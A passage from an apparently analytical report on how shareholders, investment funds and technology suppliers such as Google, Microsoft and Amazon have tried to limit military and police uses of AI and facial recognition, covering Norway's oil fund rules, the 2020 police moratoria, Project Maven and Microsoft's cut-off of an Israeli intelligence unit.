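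Alphabet's founders were always going to decide the vote on military uses, because they hold most of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. A 2026 proposal to give every share one vote got 31 per cent. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have got 96 per cent without the Class B shares, which implies that those shares cast about two-thirds of the votes. If the proportions were similar in the vote on military uses, the 4.5 per cent support for that proposal was equivalent to about 14 per cent of the other votes, so it would have lost even without the Class B shares.

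Palantir is a better example of founders blocking a change. One of the Microsoft filers says that 56 per cent of Palantir's investors, excluding insiders, voted for an assessment of the company's effect on human rights. Palantir's three founders have special shares designed to give them just under half of all votes. If they vote against a proposal, 56 per cent of the remaining votes is little more than a quarter of the total.

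Amazon has only one class of shares, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of them. Some shareholders have repeatedly asked for an independent review of how customers use the company's surveillance products, but each proposal has failed. Large asset managers hold much of the stock in all these companies and rarely side with campaigners against a board on such questions.

American investors may soon find it harder to get such proposals onto a ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, has proposed rescinding the federal rule that requires companies to include them (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft has promised to keep accepting them through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The promise settled a demand from the National Legal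 and Policy Center, a conservative group that files its own proposals. Shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were already filing fewer proposals on social questions in 2026 than in 2024, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

### Norway changes its rules

Norway's fund relied on exclusion for two decades. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to drop, and Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, decided. In August 2025 the fund sold its stake in Caterpillar because of how Israel was using the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The US government publicly objected.

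The council was planning to look at technology companies next. In July a UN special rapporteur, Francesca Albanese, had accused Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet of giving Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, said the council's rules risked forcing the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15 per cent of the fund's shareholdings, and the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's national budget, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025).

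On 4 November 2025 Norway's parliament voted by 85 to 17 to suspend new exclusions, Bloomberg reported in *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The Labour government relied on conservative votes against its usual allies on the left. Under the temporary rules the council could still tell Norges Bank about companies that worried it, but could not recommend excluding them. The bank would follow up through talks with the companies and shareholder votes, and could still sell shares under its ordinary investment mandate, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025).

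Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the council in protest. She said the technology shares had never been at risk and the decision "had no root in reality", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). Parliament acted before the council had recommended anything on these companies, so nobody can know whether Hellestveit or parliament was right.

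Selling would have had very little financial effect on the companies. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. If it had sold all seven technology giants, which make up about a sixth of its share portfolio, their cost of capital would have risen by about a fifth of a basis point, according to the formula above with the same values for P and ρ.

The stigma of exclusion might have mattered more. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for the broadcaster NRK, writes that a place on this fund's blacklist can be a serious burden for a company. Washington's complaint about the exclusion of Caterpillar suggests the same. But that complaint led Norway to change its rules, and Stoltenberg openly acknowledged having heard it.

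The fund then turned to engagement. Reuters reported that later that November it announced it would vote for a proposal at Microsoft's annual meeting asking for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. The proposal received just over 27 per cent of the vote.

A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, reported on 15 October 2026. It wants Norges Bank, which manages Norway's Oil Fund, to generally try engagement first and exclude companies only if that fails. The fund's ethics council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The fund could also buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. Norges Bank would still publish which companies it excludes and why, but Tollersrud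 reports that the council's advice to the bank would become private.

Schjerva (2026) argues in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that two of the committee's other proposals could lead to more lenient treatment of the technology giants. Before excluding a company, Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad and diversified without it, a test Schjerva calls "too big to exclude". It would also have to consider how the company's home country might retaliate. Schjerva also mentions a separate proposal that selling a generic product should not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if a customer uses it for serious abuses. That would probably cover cloud subscriptions and general-purpose AI models as well as bulldozers.

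The government will consult on these proposals before it puts its own version to parliament, where Labour needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quotes politicians from both of those parties attacking the report, mostly over nuclear weapons.

If parliament accepts the committee's approach, the fund will be trying to influence companies whose managers know it can barely afford to divest. In the game described earlier, E, the fund's payoff from divesting, would be close to zero or below for the very largest companies, so they could ignore its complaints. The fund could still vote its shares and give managers information they want. It might have more influence over a mid-sized arms maker, whose shares it could sell with little effect on its returns.

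### From shareholders to suppliers

An AI lab that sells to a defense ministry has no vote on what the ministry does. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's result for voice therefore doesn't transfer, because it depends on a mildly concerned majority being able to overrule managers. For a ministry, that majority acts through an election or a parliament, and the lab is not part of either. The 18 per cent success rate in *Active Ownership* is also probably too optimistic a guide to a lab's influence, since those managers were listening to an owner who could vote against them.

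A lab controls a product, so its exit has more force than a shareholder's. Microsoft shares are the same whoever owns them, but a lab that leaves takes its model, its engineers and whatever safeguards it was running, and the ministry has to find a replacement. The effect on the ministry depends on how good the alternatives are. Correlation plays a similar role in the divestment formula, where the effect disappears as the targeted shares become interchangeable with the rest. If rival models are nearly as good and already running on the ministry's networks, a lab that leaves has little more influence than an investor who sells.

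The number of sellers also matters. Even the largest investment fund is a small part of the market, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, so if one leaves, it removes a large part of the supply. If two or three could keep refusing together, the effect might grow quickly, as it does in the formula when s gets large.

Hartzmark and Shue found that polluters deprived of money ran their old plants for longer. Similarly, a military deprived of the most reliable model might carry on with a worse one. It might equally do less of whatever the lab objected to. The study's data concern emissions, so they can't show which is more likely.

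Investors in an AI lab are one step further from the armed forces than the lab is. They have to persuade the lab, and the lab has to persuade the ministry or refuse it. Even if all of Microsoft's shareholders voted for the nuns' proposal, Microsoft would only be under pressure to write a report.

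## The 2020 halts on selling facial recognition to police

Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to limit sales of facial recognition software. Amazon and Microsoft specified sales to police and said they were waiting for Congress to regulate the technology, which it has not done. The 2020 promises covered police departments across the United States, whereas Google's exit from Project Maven and Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli unit each concerned a single military customer. The promises are therefore a better test of what happens when several large suppliers refuse the same buyers at once.

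Police mostly use facial recognition to identify people in photographs. The software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for faces in a database, and returns the closest matches. Even the closest match may be a different person.

### The audits

The best-known evidence of errors came from an easier task, guessing whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament, nearly half of whom had darker skin. Each system misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent, according to MIT News. Two of the systems misclassified more than 46 per cent of the women with the darkest skin, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

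The researchers had sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about two months before naming them publicly. Buolamwini and another researcher, Inioluwa Raji, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions of their software. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Public naming may have pushed the three companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon's software in 2017, so it may also have improved without Amazon being named.

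Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in testimony to a House committee. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, on a task closer to police work. Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots (Fortune, 2020). Amazon disputed the test.

The audits resemble the useful kind of complaint that *Taking Voice Seriously* describes, because they revealed a defect that the companies also wanted to fix. But a company that fixes the errors has a better product to sell to police. Civil liberties groups also objected to the surveillance itself, which the privacy group EPIC (2025) later called "just as disturbing even if the technology was 100% accurate".

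### Four days in June

The killing of George Floyd explains why three companies acted in the same week, more than a year after the audits. On 25 May 2020 a white Minneapolis police officer knelt on the neck of Floyd, an unarmed Black man, for nearly nine minutes, and protests spread across the country. Two days after the killing, Amazon's shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. The proposals failed, but two weeks later Amazon did much of what campaigners had been asking for.

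IBM was the first to stop, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter on racial justice that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition in a two-paragraph blog post. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the software to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He added that it did not currently supply them with any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

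| Company | What it ruled out | For how long | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, for any customer | No end date | Support for existing clients; systems built for one customer |
| Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition | One year, later until further notice | Groups looking for missing children and trafficking victims; Rekognition's other features |
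| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Until Congress passes a law | Federal agencies; foreign police |

Microsoft had no police customers for facial recognition when it announced its halt. Its position was much like that of the chip makers that renounced landmines after the Pentagon had stopped ordering them. IBM's promise was the broadest, but ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cited an Axios report that the company would keep supporting existing clients. Amazon had the most police business to lose. Its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, suspended its use of Rekognition.

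### How the promises held up

IBM's 2020 commitment covered only "general purpose" facial recognition, so the company could still build a system for a particular government. In 2023 it took on a contract worth about £55 million from Britain's Home Office for a platform that matches fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its commitment.

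Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, according to the Reuters report *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The company has since described the moratorium more narrowly. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon told shareholders that it covered police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. The service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published in May 2026 use the same wording and exempt searches for missing persons.

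The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. An agency needs a warrant or similar approval to track a particular person over time, except in an emergency. Agencies must also tell the public how they use the technology, and AWS gives an FBI statement as an example. These conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every investigative agency, so Amazon seems to read "police departments" literally.

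In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition in a project called Tyr. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI could use the facial recognition features, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The FBI might have wanted the software only to find objects in images. If it wanted to compare faces, the moratorium's wording probably would not have stopped it.

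A former Amazon employee, Charles Forrest, has made a more serious accusation in a British employment case. According to documents from the case, police in Britain ran Rekognition against millions of mug shots. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* notes that nobody has verified the documents, and Amazon denies breaking its moratorium. But Amazon also argued to the tribunal that a self-imposed moratorium is not a legal obligation, according to ID Tech.

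### The law that did not come

When Amazon announced its moratorium, it said that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge". Democrats had just introduced a police reform bill, but its limits on facial recognition applied to federal officers. One provision would have blocked real-time analysis of footage from their body cameras, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*. City police, the customers that Amazon and Microsoft were refusing, would have remained largely free to use the technology. The bill passed the House but not the Senate. AI Business (2021) reported that Congress had passed no meaningful law on facial recognition by the time the moratorium's one-year term ended, and Congress has passed no general law on police use since.

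Cities and states did more than the companies, and several acted first. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Washington State passed a law regulating it in March 2020 with Microsoft's support. Boston voted for a ban two weeks after the three announcements, when the protests were putting the same pressure on city councillors as on companies.

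Some governments loosened these laws within two years. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, but a year later it let them resume under conditions. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and relaxed the ban in July 2022.

### The companies that kept selling

Clearview AI has copied billions of photographs from websites and social media so that police can search them by face. In August 2020, two months after the halts, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought $224,000 of Clearview licences, according to The Verge's *ICE just signed a contract with facial recognition company Clearview AI*. In September 2025 ICE awarded the company $3.75 million under a contract worth up to $9.2 million. According to the procurement record quoted by 404 Media, the contract is for identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation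 cases and people who assault officers.

Other federal agencies have bought smaller amounts. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) arranged a one-year contract for 15 licences that let staff search more than 60 billion images, FedScoop reported. The Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person cases, and had already been using Clearview for months when it published the procurement notice (Kimery (2026), *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Clearview is also developing a tool that would research a person's background and associates after matching their face (Kimery (2026), *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*). In Britain the company is fighting a fine and an order to delete data, which it says could end its business (Burt (2026), *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

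Mobile Fortify, the most disputed American system, is a phone app that lets immigration agents photograph someone in the street and search for their face. Its software comes from the Japanese electronics maker NEC, which the Department of Homeland Security named as the supplier, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. By February 2026 ICE had used it in the field 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. WIRED also found that the app cannot reliably verify who someone is.

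Local police can now get facial recognition without buying it. The tracking project describes another app for local officers who do immigration work under agreements with ICE. It scans a face and displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported in June on a plan to give ICE's technology to thousands of local police. If a company refuses to sell to police departments but sells to federal agencies, its software could still be used by local police.

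Police abroad have also kept using facial recognition. In April 2026 the High Court in London upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, had been stopped after the software mistook him for his brother, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

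### Did the halts reduce police use or move it?

At the time, some people expected the halts to help lawmakers regulate facial recognition. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) raised this possibility in its headline. If the industry's biggest companies thought the technology needed rules, a politician could vote for rules without looking hostile to business or the police. Meanwhile, police departments might put off buying the technology.

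On the day he announced Microsoft's refusal, Smith himself warned that responsible companies could "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", in remarks quoted by Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*. He was arguing that Congress had to act because companies could not solve the problem alone.

Purchase records could help to show whether Amazon's halt reduced police use of facial recognition or mostly moved sales to its rivals. Researchers would need to find out how many of the departments that used Rekognition in June 2020 bought a rival product within a year and how many went without. They would also need monthly search counts from those departments and from similar ones that had always used another supplier, to separate the effect of the halt from general growth in use. Wrongful arrests per thousand searches would show whether the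 replacements were worse. The United States has no national register of which police departments use facial recognition or who supplies it, so researchers would have to collect these data from each department.

The available evidence gives neither side much support. Congress did not act, and the first city bans came before the halts. But there is also little sign that sales moved to rivals, because Microsoft had no police customers to lose. ICE's purchase from Clearview in August 2020 is weak evidence of a switch. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a report from that February that ICE, CBP and the Justice Department were already using Clearview, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft had clearly refused to sell to immigration agencies.

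The three companies were also easy to replace. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, published a test of 189 facial recognition algorithms. In the game described earlier, L, the value to police of keeping any one supplier, was close to zero. L hardly rose when three suppliers refused together, because dozens of others were still selling.

The problems with Mobile Fortify are also hard to blame on a careless supplier, because CBP and ICE use the same app under different rules. CBP, which developed the app, does not treat a face match as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem, according to EPIC. A June 2026 report described by Biometric Update argues that ICE officials have treated a match as definitive and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. In February 2025 the agencies' parent department had removed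 its directive on facial recognition from its website, Biometric Update reported.

Amazon's service terms would forbid what ICE allegedly does, since they require a trained person to weigh the evidence independently. The ability to set such terms is the best argument that a careful company should have kept selling. But the argument depends on Amazon finding out about a breach in a government system and being willing to cut off the customer.

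### Promises that wait for a law

Amazon and Microsoft tied their refusals to Congress passing a law, but Congress lost nothing by waiting. The refusals took a possible supplier away from police departments, which could not pass the law and could buy from other companies. Such a refusal puts pressure on legislators only if they want the product back on sale, or if the police want it enough to lobby for rules.

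The two companies were also vague about what the law should say. Microsoft asked for one grounded in human rights, and Amazon for "appropriate rules", so either could have accepted a weak law and started selling again. There was still no law when Amazon's one-year moratorium ran out, and the company extended it without explanation, according to Computer Weekly. The limit is now a clause in terms that Amazon writes and can change.

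Amazon's clause has lasted more than six years, longer than the bans in Virginia and New Orleans. But it covers only Rekognition, while a state ban applies to police whichever company they buy from.

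## Google's exit from Project Maven and Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli unit

Google and Microsoft each refused a single military customer, and it is easier to track what one customer did afterwards than what thousands of police departments did. Google stopped working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, before the Pentagon had come to rely on the company's work. Microsoft cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, after storing data for the unit for about three years.

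### What Google built

American drones were recording far more video than Air Force analysts could watch. Maven used machine learning to label vehicles, buildings and other objects in the footage, so analysts knew where to look. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon wanted the software to detect 38 classes of object.

Google started work on Project Maven in late 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal, so its name was not on the Pentagon's contract. The Intercept (2018) obtained emails in which Google's sales team noted that its terms with ECS restricted press releases. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, worried that journalists would decide Google was "secretly building AI weapons". The sales team expected $15 million over 18 months and as much as $250 million in the coming years, according to VentureBeat (2018). Google's parent company, Alphabet,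 took in nearly $13 million an hour in 2017, so the $15 million was little more than an hour's sales.

In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the letter in full. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military could easily use it to help with both once Google delivered it. They also rejected the argument that Google's involvement was justified because Microsoft and Amazon were taking part. They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology".

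More than a dozen employees resigned. The Washington Times (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told staff Google would let the contract run until March 2019, with "no follow-on". In the game described earlier, Google's managers were in the government's position and its engineers in the citizen's. The managers gave way because the engineers could easily find other jobs and were worth far more to Google than the contract.

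A week later Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. These commitments were less than the staff had asked for. The wording might not have ruled out Maven, because Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling trucks in drone video is to save analysts time.

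### Who took over the work

Google finished the contract before it left. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, said his team "got products we were very pleased with", according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. Like the JASON scientists, Google's engineers had already given the Pentagon much of what it wanted. The Intercept (2019) reported that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff in early 2019 that the company had worked closely with the Pentagon on the transition. The company that took over was still going to rent ordinary computing power from Google for some of the work.

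By that March Anduril, a new defense company, was working on Maven, and Palantir had joined by the end of the year. ECS Federal stayed on the project. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* describes a $142 million Maven contract with ECS whose public record the Pentagon later deleted on national security grounds.

Palantir expanded Maven far beyond labelling images. Officers can use its Maven Smart System to choose a target, match it with a weapon and pass on the order. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

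In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision algorithms had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Much of this technology came from Maven, so the staff who wrote to Pichai had been right about how it would be used.

Tadjdeh reported in *Google Versus The Pentagon* (2018) that current and former officials had feared Google's withdrawal could be disastrous for the project. The withdrawal may have caused some delay, but there is no public evidence of a long one. Shanahan seemed relieved that the dispute had come early and not "on the verge of a conflict or a crisis".

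### The Pentagon's ethics principles

Google's exit may have had more effect on policy than on Maven. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, drafted by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) writes that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked for the principles after the revolt at Google, because the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance. Klare works on arms control and took part in the board's consultations.

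The timing is consistent with Google's exit having influenced the Pentagon. Greene announced the company's departure on 1 June 2018. On 11 July, a Pentagon official, Brendan McCord, told a public meeting of the board in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, that the department wanted its help with AI principles (C4ISRNET, 2018). An unnamed official later told the columnist David Ignatius that it would not have been enough to say "we're the good guys" (*Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*).

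The board's supporting document gives a different explanation. It confirms the July request but describes the work as support for the 2019 defense act, which required the head of the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to develop ethical policies. President Trump signed the act on 13 August, a month after the request, so the act cannot be the whole explanation, although Congress had been working on the text for months. The document's list of reasons for acting now includes competition with authoritarian states and a need for trust. The list does not mention Google, and it attributes the military's weak ties with private companies to thirty years of decline.

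Other evidence suggests that officials were already interested. The Pentagon sent Congress an AI strategy in June 2018 that had military ethics as one of its five pillars, and it must have started writing the strategy well before Greene's announcement. The board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, said that the demand for ethical principles came from inside the department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy. But Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), which reported his remarks, also described the effort as partly a response to Maven, and Marcuse expected the principles to calm suspicions in Silicon Valley.

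The Pentagon would probably have written some kind of AI ethics policy without the revolt. Google's exit more plausibly made officials act sooner and consult more widely. Over 15 months the board collected almost 200 pages of public comments and heard from more than 100 experts, including a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It also consulted two Google employees and Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI. The board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had previously been chairman of Google. People connected with Google were therefore still helping to write the Pentagon's rules after the company left the project.

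The principles went further than Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. Under them, people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" over all the Pentagon's AI, including software that only suggests targets. The department should also avoid unintended bias, make its systems traceable and reliable, and be able to shut them down. Board members argued about the shutdown requirement before voting, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Klare reports that some thought the draft left too much to chance, so they specified that a person or an automatic mechanism must be able to switch a system off.

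The principles are goals, and the Pentagon decides for itself whether it has met them. The Defense Innovation Board wrote in its *AI Principles* that it had not designed them to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Lucy Suchman, a sociologist who took part in the consultations, objected that the word "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations". Shanahan said the principles were deliberately broad, to avoid restricting soldiers with rules that might go out of date, and that they were helping to win back the technology industry, according to PBS News Hour's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

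The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous weapons to follow the principles, so they outlasted the officials who adopted them. The revision that Trump ordered in June 2026 may drop them. No public example shows a commander calling off a strike, or the Pentagon cancelling a system, because of the principles.

### Google goes back to military work

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. In November 2019 Walker appeared on stage with Shanahan and played down the break with the Pentagon, saying that leaving Maven had been a decision about "a discrete contract". In December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's replacement cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

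On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, less than seven years after making them. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Transformer.

When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about 1,000. About 4,000 had signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Alphabet's workforce grew from roughly 85,000 to about 190,000 between the two protests, so the share of employees who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent to about half a per cent. Managers told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

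*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports several reasons why staff now have less influence. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs across the industry have also made it riskier to quit. Some employees had not heard about the deal.

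Refusing has also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it gave up a small contract, and the Pentagon responded by trying to win companies back. By 2026 the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted them. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He then resigned and explained his decision in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, but the deal went ahead.

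### The Israeli phone archive

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The unit had collected millions of calls over three years, according to AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza.

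Microsoft opened a new review on 15 August. The company's standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

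By then the unit had probably moved most of the archive, which had been stored in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. It appears to have transferred the data out of the country within days of the Guardian's first story, according to a later Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the archive on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the calls are now.

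Microsoft kept most of its business with the Israeli military. Smith told staff that the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, told The Verge that "the vast majority" of the military contract remained intact. The group had staged a sit-in at Smith's office less than a month before the decision, so Microsoft was under pressure from its staff as well as the press. Microsoft published a summary of its review in June 2026 but has not announced a wider cut-off.

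### What a cloud company can see

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith said that Microsoft never looked at the Israeli ministry's files, because it promises customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages.

A cloud company bills customers for what they use, so it knows how much data each account holds, in which data centre, and which services the account runs. These records can raise suspicion without confirming it. The Guardian put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, which could hold about 280 million hours of calls at the standard rate for digital telephone audio, or about 4 million hours of drone video at 2 gigabytes an hour. If the same account also runs a lot of transcription and translation, the data is more likely to be phone calls. Emails from engineers who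 helped to set up the system might show what it is for.

Microsoft needed someone who had seen inside the system to tell it whose calls they were. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside the company "had information we could not access". A cloud company's promise of privacy attracts customers, but it also prevents the company from enforcing its own rules against them. An AI developer has a better chance of catching misuse if its contract lets it run classifiers on each request.

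### Leaving early and cutting off late

| Test | Google and Maven | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Did practice change? | The Pentagon kept using AI on drone video, but adopted ethics principles | The unit moved its archive; no sign that it stopped the surveillance |
| Did the supplier cause it? | Partly, for the principles | The press report came first and seems to have prompted the move |
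| Did it last? | The principles survived at least until 2023; Google's weapons pledge ended in 2025 | No sign that Microsoft has restored the services |

Google left when it had little to lose, but for the same reason the Pentagon could easily replace it. Officials seem to have worried less about losing Google than about other companies and engineers following it. Google's exit put pressure on the Pentagon while it seemed others might follow, and the pressure faded as more companies took military work.

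Microsoft's cut-off hurt Unit 8200 less than the unit's reliance on Azure for its archive would suggest, because a customer can copy files to other servers far faster than it can replace software that thousands of people use every day. Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude, whereas Unit 8200 had seven weeks' notice and apparently needed only days to move its data. Microsoft could have frozen the archive on 6 August, but that would have meant seizing a government's intelligence files on the basis of a newspaper report, which would have alarmed its other government customers.

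A selective cut-off leaves the supplier with more to withdraw. Microsoft could still threaten to end the rest of its Israeli contract, while after March 2019 Google had little to withhold from Maven except ordinary computing power, which other companies also sell. Customers can guard against such threats in advance. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's large cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021, forbids the two companies to cut off Israeli agencies, even if the agencies break the companies' terms of service. Israeli officials had reportedly asked for this because they expected employees and shareholders to press the companies to leave.

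## AI developers and Pentagon policy on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Google's exit from Maven may have hurried the Pentagon into writing ethics principles for AI. The leading labs in generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, instead took the Pentagon's money, briefed its officials and commented on its plans. If this gave them influence over policy, some policy documents should contain sentences that a lab asked for.

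No published Pentagon policy contains a limit on the military's use of generative AI that outsiders can trace to an AI developer's request. Officials seem to have listened to developers on other subjects, such as how quickly the government should buy new models and how long it may test them before release.

### Rules older than the labs

Several of the safeguards that AI labs now cite predate the labs' involvement with the military. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded and nine years before Anthropic was, and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles date from 2020. The Department of the Air Force's list of AI policies also includes a 2021 Pentagon memo on putting the principles into practice. The Defense Innovation Board consulted Amodei on the principles, but nobody has shown that he changed the wording.

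When OpenAI cited Directive 3000.09 in its 2026 contract, it was therefore relying on a limit that the Pentagon had written for itself.

### Task Force Lima

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, set up Task Force Lima to find out where generative AI could help the armed forces and what could go wrong. Some of the services were wary, and that autumn the Space Force told its staff to temporarily stop using web-based chatbots. Hicks said in November that the task force had found more than 180 possible uses, but that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethics principles.

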